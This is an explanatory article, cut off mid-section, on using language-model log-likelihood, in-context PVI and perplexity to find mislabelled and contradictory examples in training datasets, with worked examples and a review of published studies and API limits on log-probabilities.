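# Using in-context log-likelihood to find errors and inconsistencies in training datasets

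## What does it mean to audit a dataset with a language model's predictions?

A labelled dataset pairs text with judgements about it, called labels. For example, it might pair a film review with "positive" or "negative", a request to a chatbot with "harmful" or "harmless", or two candidate answers with a record of which one an annotator preferred. Developers use these pairs to train models and to measure how good they are. Some of the labels are wrong. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022), a survey that re-tests eighteen detection methods, puts the share of wrong annotations at around 2% in several well-known language datasets, and at more than 5% in some. Checking every label by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers look for automatic ways to choose which examples a person should reread. One way is to have a language model predict each label, then reread first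 the examples whose recorded labels it predicts badly.

### Six film reviews

The table below shows a toy sentiment dataset. The fifth review is shortened from one in IMDB, a real collection of film reviews. The other reviews and all the probabilities are invented.

| Review | Label in the dataset | Probability of that label, given the other five examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Two hours I will never get back." | negative | 0.97 |
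| "A warm, funny film with a perfect cast." | positive | 0.98 |
| "The plot falls apart after ten minutes." | negative | 0.95 |
| "I have already seen it three times." | positive | 0.90 |
| "The movie was better than I expected … Definitely would recommend." | negative | 0.02 |
| "Dull, loud and far too long." | negative | 0.98 |

To fill in a row, the auditor puts the other five reviews and their labels into the model's prompt, adds the row's own review without its label, and reads off the probability the model gives to the recorded label coming next. The model gives five of the labels a high probability and gives a low one to the label on the recommendation, which is visibly wrong. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) lists this review among the errors that a model flagged and crowd workers then confirmed. Their model learned from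 training on the dataset, not from examples in a prompt.

### Tokens, log-likelihood and the prompt

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. At each position in a text the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The log-likelihood of a label is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it:

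ln(0.98) ≈ −0.02, while ln(0.02) ≈ −3.91.

The score is near zero when the model gives the label a high probability, and it becomes more negative as that probability falls. When a label spans several tokens, logarithms turn the product of their probabilities into a sum. They also make it easier to tell small probabilities apart, the range where suspicious labels fall. For example, 0.02 and 0.0002 are both close to zero, but their natural logarithms are −3.9 and −8.5. Some papers use base 2 and report bits, in which case 0.02 becomes −5.64. Others drop the minus sign and call the result the loss, so a high loss means a low log-likelihood.

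Using labelled examples in a prompt is called in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term with GPT-3, which could often learn a task from a few demonstrations with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights by training the model further on new data.

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model given examples in its prompt learns a new task or recognises one from training. This matters for an audit, since a label could score low because it conflicts with the other labels in the prompt or with what the model learned in pretraining. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues filled prompts with examples randomly labelled True or False. Depending on the dataset, these prompts still produced 53% to 93% of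 the accuracy gain that many correctly labelled examples give over no examples. The experiment measured how well models predict labels, not whether they find errors, but it suggests that the examples in a prompt partly serve to show the model which task it is doing, and that much of the judgement comes from pretraining.

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, base models are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions, and developers fine-tune them to make assistants. This weakness matters little for scoring labels, because continuing a list of reviews and labels is the kind of prediction a model learns to make in pretraining. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues,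 2025), the main work on predicting each label in a dataset from all the others, relies on base models.

The context window, the most text a model can read at once, limits how many examples fit into a prompt. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens held 10 to 100 examples of a typical task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification page from September 2026, lists a window of one million tokens, and Google's *Long context* reports at least that for many Gemini models. At Google's conversion rate from tokens to words, a million tokens would hold roughly 8,000 to 10,000 reviews of 75 words each, but the training half of IMDB has 25,000 reviews.

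The score can reflect things other than label errors. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs* (2025) compares the log-likelihood of a whole example with and without other examples from its dataset in the prompt, and uses the difference to judge whether the model saw that dataset during training. The meaning of a low or high score depends on what else could have produced it.

### What can be wrong with an example

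The simplest case is a wrong label. Klie and colleagues call a label incorrect if the example has one true label and the dataset records another. They give an example from CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text in which annotators marked names as people, places or organisations. The South African city of Durban is labelled as a person there.

In-context scores sometimes pick out examples whose labels appear to be wrong. In *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a few examples from CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as linguistically acceptable or unacceptable, and measured how much seeing a sentence raised or lowered the log-likelihood of its label. Among the sentences labeled unacceptable, "John wrote books." had the lowest score, −11.26 bits, meaning that seeing the sentence made its label about 2,450 times less probable. Among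 those labeled acceptable, the lowest score was −13.37 bits, for a garbled question about rain and the flow of a river. Lu and colleagues consider both labels wrong. They came to suspect the labels after using the hardest examples as demonstrations and seeing accuracy on CoLA drop from 75.7% to 72.3%. The result is encouraging, but it rests on two sentences that the researchers judged themselves, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

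A contradiction is a fault in a pair or group of examples rather than in a single one. CoNLL-2003 labels Wimbledon as a location in a sentence that calls the tennis player Richard Krajicek "Wimbledon champion", but as "miscellaneous" in the headline of the same article. An annotation guideline could justify either label but hardly both. Other contradictions are logical. If one record rates answer A above answer B and another rates B above A, at least one of them is wrong. The same holds if a dataset marks two different answers to one arithmetic problem as correct. Finding a contradiction doesn't show which label should change. Scoring examples one at a time can also easily miss it, since each label may look plausible by itself. Wen and colleagues therefore check logical rules separately from likelihood. They also do this because a dataset in which every example has the same label is useless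 even though it is highly predictable.

Some examples are unlike the rest but correctly labeled. A review that praises a horror film for being unbearable to watch may be the only one of its kind in the dataset. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* that where examples are sparse, the data alone cannot separate a mistake from a rare case that carries real information. Deleting the rare cases does harm, because they can account for the last few points of a classifier's accuracy and for most of what it learns about underrepresented groups. Lu and colleagues found something similar in a set of medical sentences. One sentence, which says that a bacterial supplement "should be further explored", reads as advice but is labeled "no advice", and its score was −3.62 bits. The label is correct, because the annotation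 rules count recommendations about health practice or policy and exclude calls for more research. The model that produced this score was smaller than GPT-3 and could not reliably infer the rule from the few examples it was given.

Finally, some examples have no single right label. In "They were visiting relatives", the word "visiting" can be a verb or an adjective, and Klie and colleagues treat neither answer as an error. George and colleagues give a definition that also covers such cases. They suppose that each label has a true probability for a given text, and call an example mislabelled if the probability of its recorded label is below some threshold. If 99% of competent readers would call a text harmless and 1% harmful, whether "harmful" is an error depends on the threshold. A project concerned with minority readings may choose a different threshold from one that wants the majority answer.

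In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate labelling errors from legitimate disagreement by experiment. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason. In one pair, a newspaper insert costs as little as 5 or 6 cents in the first sentence and as much as $5 in the second. The annotators had used all three labels for this pair. On review, those who had chosen "implies" and "contradicts" rejected their own reasons, so both labels counted as errors, although two other annotators still found the reason for "contradicts" sound. After errors were removed,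 the 500 pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) has since used the same data to estimate the difficulty of each item separately from consistent differences between annotators.

When a text has two defensible labels, a good model should give the recorded one a probability near one half. Changing the label would only replace one defensible answer with another, so the useful response is to clarify the labeling guidelines or keep both labels.

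### Measuring how well an audit works

Some detection methods classify each example as an error or not, but log-likelihood only gives a score, so the auditor must choose a cutoff for flagging examples. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, 50 of them with wrong labels. The auditor flags the 100 examples with the lowest scores, rereads them, and finds 40 errors. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are wrong, here 40%. Recall is the share of wrong examples that were flagged, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Flagging more examples usually raises recall but lowers precision.

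Two common measures evaluate the whole ranking, without fixing the length of the list. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example is ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The area under the precision-recall curve, which some papers report as average precision, summarises precision across all levels of recall. For a random ranking, this area is about equal to the share of errors in the data, which is 0.05 in this example.

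AUROC and precision-recall figures can give very different impressions when errors are rare. The auditor above caught 80% of the wrong labels and raised a false alarm on about 6% of the correct ones. At the same two rates, in a dataset with only 10 wrong labels per 1,000, it would flag 8 errors and about 62 correct labels, and precision would drop from 40% to 11%. AUROC would not change, because it depends only on how the score ranks good and bad examples against each other. For someone who pays people to reread flagged examples, the precision-recall figures better reflect the cost.

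Papers also report precision and recall for a list of fixed length, which limits how high recall can be. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked 878 labels, of which 129 were errors by their definition, and looked at the top 100, so no method could have reached a recall above 78%.

### Four sources of evidence

In-context likelihood, used in the six-review example, comes from a model that has the other labelled examples in its prompt and whose weights are not updated. A classifier trained on the dataset gives a comparable probability for examples held out of its training. Chong and colleagues rank examples by this probability, and confident learning uses the same kind of output. Influence methods look for the training examples that pushed a trained model towards its mistakes. *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery* (2023) uses this approach to trace poor results on a validation set back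 to mislabelled examples in data on offensive and toxic language. The remaining approach is to ask a model to judge a text, with instructions but no examples, and compare its answer with the label.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had experts review examples from four datasets about factual consistency where the predictions of four language models disagreed with the dataset's label. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels they sampled. When the models' combined confidence in a different answer exceeded 95%, the dataset was wrong over two thirds of the time. One such label marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a source text that names Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for that year. The experts did not review examples where the models agreed with the dataset, so a wrong label that the models shared would have been counted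 as correct, and the true error rates may be higher.

Few studies have directly tested in-context likelihood as an error detector, and much of what is known about low-probability labels comes from trained classifiers. Both methods assume that most of the labels are right, because they infer the task from the dataset under audit and detect errors as departures from the pattern set by the correct labels. George and colleagues warn that detectors of this family may fail when there is too much noise for the model to pick up the pattern. Errors that all point the same way cause problems at much lower rates. If annotators had marked all but one of the sarcastic reviews in a dataset as positive, the model could treat the mistake as the pattern and flag the one correct label. A base model has some protection because it learned about sarcasm in pretraining, but that protection weakens the more closely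 the model follows the labels in the prompt.

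## How is the score of a single example computed?

Suppose a dataset labels requests to a chatbot as harmful or not, and it labels "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?" as harmful. An auditor can score this example with a base model in the same way as the six film reviews. Small choices in the scoring can change the result a good deal. All the figures for this request are invented.

### From prompt to probability

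The auditor first chooses the context, the labelled examples that go into the prompt. They can be a random sample of the dataset or the examples most similar to the target. Similar examples are more informative, but the model also copies their mistakes. In *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed Llama 2 7B, a small model with downloadable weights, one solved question about the smallest unit of an organ, then asked it for the smallest unit of living things. The model repeated the answer from the solved question, both when it was "Cells" and when it was the wrong answer "Earth". On two classification tasks, wrong labels barely reduced accuracy when the context was random, but reduced it considerably when the context contained the examples most similar to each test input.

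A random context is therefore the safer default for an audit. The auditor should also keep copies of the target text out of the context, because a duplicate with the same wrong label would make that label look probable.

Next, the auditor writes every example in the same format and puts the target last:

```
0 = harmless, 1 = harmful

Request: What is the capital of Peru?
Label: 0

Request: Write a fake invoice so I can cheat my landlord.
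Label: 1

Request: How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?
Label:
```

Say the model gives a probability of 0.864 to "0", 0.036 to "1", and the remaining 0.10 to tokens that are not labels at all, such as a line break. Dividing by the total for the permitted labels removes that remainder:

P(harmful) = 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.864) = 0.04, and P(harmless) = 0.96.

If the permitted labels together get only a few percent, the model has not understood the format, and the normalised figures mean little.

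The last step is to compute the margin, which is the log-likelihood of the recorded label minus that of the most likely alternative. Here it is log₂(0.04 / 0.96) ≈ −4.6 bits. With two labels, the margin ranks examples in the same order as the normalised probability, but with three or more it can also distinguish examples whose recorded labels are equally probable. Suppose the recorded labels of two examples both have a probability of 0.30. In the first, the other two labels have 0.36 and 0.34, so the margin is −0.3 bits and the example looks ambiguous. In the second, they have 0.69 and 0.01, so the margin is −1.2 bits and the example looks more like a mistake, with the 0.69 label as the suggested correction.

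### The leave-one-out score

In the purest version of the method, the context is the whole dataset except the target. The leave-one-out score of example *i* is

s_i = log P(y_i | x_i, all other labelled examples),

where x_i is the text and y_i is the recorded label. The model must not see y_i in the prompt, since it could then simply copy it. When the dataset is too large for the context window, a sample of the other examples stands in for all of them. Adding up the scores of every example gives the mutual predictability of the dataset, which helps with finding contradictions.

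Before anyone used this sum to search for labels, Ye and Durrett (2023) used it to choose explanations for prompts, in *Explanation Selection Using Unlabeled Data for Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. Their prompts contained a fixed set of eight or nine solved problems, each with an explanation of its answer, and they wanted the wording of the explanations that would make the model most accurate on new problems. One of their criteria was how well the model predicted each answer in the prompt from the other problems, explanations and answers.

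Computing this score for every combination is impractical, because eight problems with eight candidate explanations each allow about 16.8 million combinations. Ye and Durrett therefore approximated it. They scored each explanation and answer with only one other solved problem and its explanation in the prompt, then added up the results. For the same eight problems, this requires 3,584 probabilities. The shortcut could also reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out scoring in an audit, but it loses whatever the model learns from seeing many examples together.

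The approximate score helped on only some tasks. Ye and Durrett compared the best of 16 combinations chosen using the score with the best of 16 random ones. Using the score gave 80.6% accuracy against 78.6% on commonsense questions, and 77.4% against 76.5% on yes-or-no questions that need several steps. There was almost no difference on school mathematics. On deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using the score gave a worse result, at 76.5% against 80.1%. These results are about explanations attached to correct answers, so they provide little evidence about finding wrong labels.

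### Common labels, label wording and example order

A label can have a low log-likelihood for reasons unrelated to the text of the example, such as being rare in the context. If 95% of the requests in the context are labeled harmless, the model will give "harmful" a probability of around 0.05 before it processes the next request. This lowers the scores of correct "harmful" labels, so a ranking by raw score will put many of them near the top of the list of examples to reread.

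The wording of the label also affects the score. GPT-3's tokenizer splits "unacceptable" into two tokens, "un" and "acceptable", so its score is a sum of two terms, while "acceptable" may have only one. A label that is a common word can also get a higher probability than a rare synonym, whatever the text. In their study of in-context PVI, Lu and colleagues avoided the first problem by replacing labels with numbers, so that each label was one token. After each sentence from CoLA, their prompt asked whether it was "(0) unacceptable, or (1) acceptable", so the model was still given the meaning of each number. Even with numbers, a model may be biased towards giving 1 a higher probability than 0.

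Scores also depend on which examples are in the context and on their order. Lu and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found in-context learning very sensitive to both.

Two corrections deal with most of this. One uses a null prompt, which keeps the labels in the context but leaves out all the texts. For CoLA, the null prompt is a column of answers, such as 1, 0, 0, 1, followed by a blank for the next answer. The probability the model assigns to a label in that blank reflects how common the label is in the context and how likely the model is to produce that token regardless of context. The auditor can subtract the logarithm of this probability from the score.

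The other correction is to score the example in several contexts, each with a different sample and order, and average the log-likelihoods:

average score = (1/M) × [log P(y | x, C₁) + … + log P(y | x, C_M)].

Suppose the recorded label has probabilities of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.60 in three contexts. The average of the base-2 logarithms is −2.90 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 0.13. Averaging the probabilities first would give 0.25, because the one favourable context would count for more. A label whose probability varies this much between contexts needs more contexts before anyone draws a conclusion from its score.

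### PVI and in-context PVI

The null-prompt correction has a basis in information theory. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced pointwise V-usable information, or PVI, which measures how much a text helps a particular kind of model to predict its label. The "V" stands for the family of models under study. Their method fine-tunes two copies of a model. One copy, g′, learns from texts and their labels. The other, g, learns from the same labels paired with empty texts, so all it can learn is how common each label is. For a held-out example with text x and label y,

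PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y),

where ∅ is the empty text. A PVI of 2 bits means that reading the text made the label four times more probable. A negative PVI means that it made the label less probable, so the model would have done better to go by the label frequencies alone.

Ethayarajh and colleagues name mislabelling as one of many possible causes of a negative value. They looked at the ten sentences in a CoLA test set that scored lowest with the language model BERT, and judged some to be mislabelled. "Cynthia chewed." was marked ungrammatical and scored −3.51 bits, although "chew" can be used without an object. But the lowest-scoring sentence, at −4.62 bits, was "Wash you!", which was also marked ungrammatical, and few readers would dispute that label.

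Lu and colleagues replaced the two fine-tuned models with two prompts to a single model G:

in-context PVI = −log₂ G[p](y) + log₂ G[p′](y).

Here p′ is the ordinary prompt, with labelled examples followed by the target text, and p is the null prompt. The method needs only a few labelled examples and no training.

For the kitchen-knife request, suppose the null prompt gives "harmful" a normalised probability of 0.5. With the request in the prompt it was 0.04, so

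in-context PVI = −log₂ 0.5 + log₂ 0.04 = 1 − 4.64 = −3.64 bits.

Reading the request made its recorded label 12.5 times less probable. If harmful requests were rare and the label had a probability of only 0.05 under the null prompt, the same probability of 0.04 given the request would produce a score of 4.32 − 4.64 = −0.32 bits, which looks unremarkable.

That second result shows a weakness of the correction. The model still gives 96% to "harmless", and the label is still wrong. In-context PVI measures how far the text moved the prediction, and the probability of a rare label is already low without the text, so it has little room to fall. An auditor looking for false "harmful" labels should therefore check the normalised probability alongside the PVI, or use a context with equal numbers of each label so that the null probabilities start out equal.

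### How stable are the scores?

The main evidence on stability comes from Lu and colleagues, who computed in-context PVI on seven datasets. Three were about whether one sentence follows from another. The others were CoLA, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, a set of medical sentences labelled by how strongly they give advice, and a set about causal claims in research findings. They used eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest being a version of GPT-3. For each setting, they drew three random sets of context examples and compared the scores that the same texts received with each set.

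The correlation between scores from different sets averaged 0.55, with a median of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was above 0.6 in 59.4% of cases and below 0.3 in 22.9%. Changing the number of examples gave similar results, with an average of 0.44 and a median of 0.74. Lu and colleagues call the scores quite stable, partly because a statistical test found no significant difference between the sets in nearly all cases. But that test compares average scores, and two contexts with the same average can still rank the examples in very different orders. An audit depends on the order. At a correlation of 0.55, the scores from one context account for only about 30% of the variance in the scores from another.

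Scores from better models may depend less on the context. Every model in the study except GPT-3 had an average accuracy between 36% and 40% across the seven datasets, where the tasks had two, three or four possible labels and random guessing would give about 39%. Scores from models that can't do the task are bound to depend heavily on the context. The correlations pool all the models, so they don't show how stable GPT-3's scores were, and GPT-3 is now far behind current models. Scores from fine-tuned models were more stable. Ethayarajh and colleagues found correlations above 0.85 when they trained BERT from different random starting points on SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs.

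Averaging scores over several contexts should make them more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a longer test will be, gives a rough estimate of the gain. If single-context scores correlate at 0.55, averages over five contexts should correlate at about 0.86. If single-context scores correlate at 0.30, the averages should correlate at about 0.68. The formula assumes that the contexts are interchangeable and their errors independent. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the contexts share, such as a mistake that runs through the whole dataset. Lu and colleagues used only one set of examples to pick out the hardest sentences, and they recommend that future work take prompt variation into account.

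### Difficulty is not error

Even a perfectly stable score would only measure how hard a label is for the model to predict. GPT-3's accuracy was 1% on the fifth of examples with the lowest in-context PVI and 98% on the fifth with the highest. This gap follows almost directly from how the score is defined, because a model that gives the recorded label a low probability will usually predict another one. A low score doesn't show whether the recorded label or the model's prediction is right.

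The kitchen-knife label scored −3.64 bits, almost the same as a correctly labelled sentence in the medical advice dataset that calls for a supplement to be "further explored". Another sentence in that dataset, which reports that a drug "was more effective than placebo", scored −3.46 bits. Its label, "no advice", is also correct, because the annotation rules don't count experimental results as advice. Two sentences about causal claims scored around −5 bits; they contained words such as "association" in positions where the rules ignore them.

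The hardest training examples for GPT-3 in MultiNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, show that sorting by lowest score first can put a correct label ahead of a wrong one. The pair with the lowest score, −12.07 bits, is labelled "neutral", meaning that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. That label looks right, because the second sentence mentions a focus group that the first does not. A pair labelled "entailment" scored higher, at −6.79 bits, but its label looks wrong. Its first sentence says that lowland farms had more nutritious grazing land, and its second says that "another shift in the economy was found to be more nutritious".

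Scores also differ between classes. Among the first 500 training examples of SNLI, the lowest score for a pair labelled "entailment" was −1.49 bits, while the lowest for "contradiction" was −8.32. A single cutoff at −3 bits would flag none of the entailment pairs. It is better to rank examples within each label, or at least look at the lowest scores of each label separately.

Low scores partly reflect disagreement between people about how to read a text. Lu and colleagues compared GPT-3's scores on 500 pairs each from MultiNLI and SNLI with how far the five annotators who had labelled each pair agreed. The correlation was weak, at 0.22 for MultiNLI and 0.17 for SNLI.

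### Free-text answers

When the "label" is a written answer, the auditor can't list the permitted alternatives and normalise over them. The log-likelihood of the answer is the sum over its tokens, and longer answers tend to get lower sums. A 20-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.8 has a log-likelihood of −4.46. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.2 has −3.22, so it looks less suspicious than the long one, although the model found each of its words much harder to predict. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects this. Perplexity puts that average back on an ordinary scale:

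perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | all earlier tokens)),

where T is the number of tokens. The long answer has a perplexity of 1.25 and the short one a perplexity of 5. Averaging has a cost, however. One wrong number in a long and otherwise correct answer will hardly change the average, so it helps to look at the least probable tokens as well.

Gao and colleagues tested whether perplexity separates right answers from wrong ones. They joined each question to its answer and computed the perplexity of the whole text with Llama 2 7B. Some of the wrong answers were unrelated to the question, and others were plausible mistakes written by ChatGPT. Wrong answers had higher perplexity on average, but the difference was too small to separate them reliably from right ones. The prompts contained no examples, so this result is evidence about likelihood scoring in general rather than in-context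 scoring.

They explain that perplexity mixes two things. Inherent perplexity is how unfamiliar the question and its correct answer are to the model, and matching perplexity is the extra amount that comes from a wrong answer. A hard mathematics problem with a correct solution can easily have a higher perplexity than an everyday question with a wrong answer.

The formula adds to the problem because it gives the question's tokens as much weight as the answer's. For example, a passage and question might have 100 tokens with an average log-likelihood of −2.5, followed by a one-token answer. If a wrong answer has a log-likelihood of −8 where the right one would have −0.1, it is about 2,700 times less probable, but the perplexity of the whole text is only 8% higher. An auditor can avoid this dilution by averaging over the answer alone, with the question as context, although questions would still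 differ in difficulty.

To deal with that difference, Gao and colleagues proposed local perplexity ranking, which compares each example only with similar ones. They wanted to keep wrong answers out of few-shot prompts. The method first finds the four examples whose text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) are closest to the candidate's. It then ranks the candidate and these four neighbours by perplexity. If the candidate falls in the half with higher perplexity, the method replaces it with its nearest neighbour from the other half. They reasoned that similar questions are about equally hard for the model, so a candidate with an unusually high perplexity probably has a wrong answer.

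On SciQ, a set of science questions, the researchers replaced 60% of the answers with unrelated ones. Prompts built from random examples gave 28.2% accuracy, and local ranking raised it to 42.0%. When the prompts used the examples most similar to each question, local ranking raised accuracy from 29.3% to 48.1%. With plausible wrong answers, which are closer to real annotation errors, the gain for random examples was smaller, from 49.5% to 58.9%.

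Gao and colleagues also tried choosing the examples with the lowest perplexity from a large pool, instead of comparing each example with its neighbours. Averaged over four question-answering datasets, the local method did better on clean data (43.0% against 40.7%) but worse when 60% of the answers were unrelated to the question (27.9% against 30.2%). The local method took about a fifth of the computing time. It also depends on most of the neighbours being correct. For prompts built from similar examples, the gain fell from 10 percentage points at 60% noise to less than 1 point at 90%. The gain was also smaller for smaller models.

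All these figures measure how well a model answers questions after the replacement, so they don't give the method's precision or recall as an error detector. Its rule would detect errors poorly because it rejects any candidate in the worse half of its neighbourhood, which means rejecting roughly half the examples even in a dataset with no errors. This hardly matters for a prompt, since another good example replaces the rejected one. An auditor would do better to measure how far each example's perplexity exceeds its neighbours' and reread the examples with the largest gaps first. The same comparison could work for leave-one-out scores, though Gao and colleagues did not try it.

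### Which models return log-probabilities?

All of these scores require the model's probabilities, which most of the leading commercial models no longer provide. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from a request unless its reasoning effort is "none", meaning that the model answers without first writing out hidden reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept it either, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, so the company's strongest model cannot be used for this kind of scoring.

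Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. A developer, J_Kvt, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that they still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this is intended. The exchange does not cover Gemini 4.

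According to xAI's *Inference API*, the setting that requests the probabilities of alternative tokens has no effect on Grok 4.20 and later models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which describes how to call Claude models with software written for OpenAI's models, lists the log-probability settings as ignored and the corresponding part of the response as always empty. Neither interface reports an error in these cases, so an auditor should check that the response contains the requested probabilities.

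Someone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read the probability of every token, including those of very improbable labels, which a commercial service might leave out because it returns only the top few alternatives. Many of these models also come in a base version, which suits this method better than an assistant does.

With a closed model, the auditor can ask for the label many times and count the answers. If "harmful" comes back once in 25 attempts, its estimated probability is 0.04. This estimate is good enough to show that the model gives another label a much higher probability, but it is poor for ranking the most suspicious examples. A label with a true probability of 0.04 has a 36% chance of never appearing in 25 attempts. If a label never appears in 100 attempts, the auditor can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that its probability is below about 3%. Labels with probabilities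 of 0.01 and 0.0001 will often both have an estimate of zero, even though their log-likelihoods are far apart.

A commercial service's settings can distort the count further. Through the same interface, Anthropic returns one answer per request, so 25 attempts require 25 requests. Claude 4.7 and later models also sample only from the most probable tokens that together make up 99% of the total probability. If "harmless" has a probability of 0.995, "harmful" will never appear.

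By default, Claude 5 models also reason before they answer. The count then estimates how often the model gives a label after reasoning about the case, which is closer to asking the model for a judgment than to measuring in-context likelihood. That judgment may well be more accurate, but results about one kind of score don't necessarily apply to the other.

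## How well do likelihood scores find wrong labels?

Most of the evidence comes from models fine-tuned on the dataset being audited, or from models asked to judge labels with no examples in the prompt. It suggests that a low label probability is a good sign of an isolated mistake, but a much weaker sign of a mistake that many annotators share. We mostly have to infer how far this applies to in-context scores.

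### Ranking examples by a fine-tuned model's loss

Discussions of this question usually start with a 2022 study by Chong and colleagues. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model by today's standards, on the training part of a dataset. They computed the loss of every label in a held-out part and sorted the examples from highest loss to lowest. A second version first averaged the probabilities of three fine-tuned models.

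To measure recall, Chong and colleagues needed datasets with known errors, and they wanted errors that people had really made. They used datasets in which several people had labelled the same text. In TweetNLP, a set of tweets with each word labelled by part of speech, experts had chosen the final labels and crowd workers had later labelled the same words. Chong and colleagues replaced some of the experts' labels with those of workers who disagreed, until 5% of the labels were wrong. They made a second version from the crowd workers' majority vote, which differed from the experts' labels on 20% of the words. For Recon, a set of legal documents, they compared non-experts' labels with experts' labels.

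Nobody knows all the errors in IMDB and Amazon Reviews, so crowd workers checked the reviews that the methods flagged. Five workers read each review, and its recorded label counted as an error unless at least three of them agreed with it.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. The baseline is confident learning applied to simpler classifiers, and the last column shows the average across the three models.

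| Dataset | Source of the wrong labels | Baseline | Fine-tuned loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | original labels | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Amazon Reviews | original labels | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Recon | non-expert annotators | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| SNLI, 5% wrong | dissenting annotators | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| TweetNLP, 5% wrong | dissenting annotators | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| TweetNLP, 20% wrong | crowd majority vote | 0.41 | 0.48 |

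The study is known for its gains of 9 to 36 points on the first three datasets, but the lists of flagged examples are easier for an auditor to interpret. In the 5% version of TweetNLP, rereading the 5% of labels with the highest loss would uncover 66% of the errors, and rereading the top 10% would uncover 88%. On SNLI, rereading the same percentages of labels would uncover 46% and 68%.

Much of the improvement over the baseline comes from using a better model. Chong and colleagues compared 13 language models on TweetNLP and found that a model's loss on the task almost completely predicted how precisely it detected errors (r² = 0.94). George and colleagues saw the same tendency with linear models and decision trees, which found errors best on the datasets where they classified best.

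The crowd checks may overstate the number of wrong labels. Chong and colleagues suspected that some workers in an earlier study had answered without reading, so they tightened the procedure and rechecked the reviews that confident learning had flagged in that study. The share counted as errors fell from 55% to 41% on IMDB and from 73% to 51% on Amazon. For about two thirds of the reviews still counted as errors on IMDB, the workers could not agree on a replacement label, so many of these reviews may be ambiguous rather than mislabeled.

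### Why random errors are easier to find

Researchers often test detectors by changing labels at random in a clean dataset. These changes don't depend on the text, so they often fall on easy examples. If "A warm, funny film with a perfect cast" is relabeled as negative, a model might give that label a probability of 0.02, which ranks the review among the most likely errors. Annotators seldom make that mistake. They are more likely to mislabel a sarcastic review, where the model might give the wrong label a probability of 0.3. Many correct labels on difficult reviews also get about 0.3, so the score can't separate them from the errors.

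Human mistakes also follow patterns that a fine-tuned model can learn. When Chong and colleagues raised the rate of random errors in TweetNLP to 20%, the model's accuracy against the experts' labels stayed high. With human errors, that accuracy fell steadily, while accuracy against equally faulty test labels seemed to improve. This is probably why ranking by loss gained so little on the version with 20% human errors, where the model had trained on the crowd's shared mistakes.

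Correcting the flagged labels shows the same problem. In the 5% version, correcting the validation and test data raised measured accuracy from 89.3% to 92.9%, close to the true accuracy of 93.0%. In the 20% version, the corrections lowered it only from 89.3% to 88.5%, although the true accuracy was 82.0%.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, changed labels in an image dataset with 1,000 classes. Their detector, which uses gradients instead of likelihood, found 97% of the labels they had changed to a random species but only 49% of those they had changed to a related one.

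A published score from randomly changed labels therefore probably overstates how well a method finds real errors, and it may not show which method to choose. George and colleagues tested detectors on the same datasets, once with random label changes and once with mistakes made by imperfect automatic labelling rules. They found no clear correlation between performance on the two kinds of error.

### Errors in written answers

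Instruction-tuning data pairs requests with written answers to teach a base model to behave like an assistant. Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023), in *Donkii*, tested likelihood scores on three such datasets. One error they found is in Alpaca, whose answers came from an OpenAI model. The answer gives the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 as 6.4 instead of 6.8.

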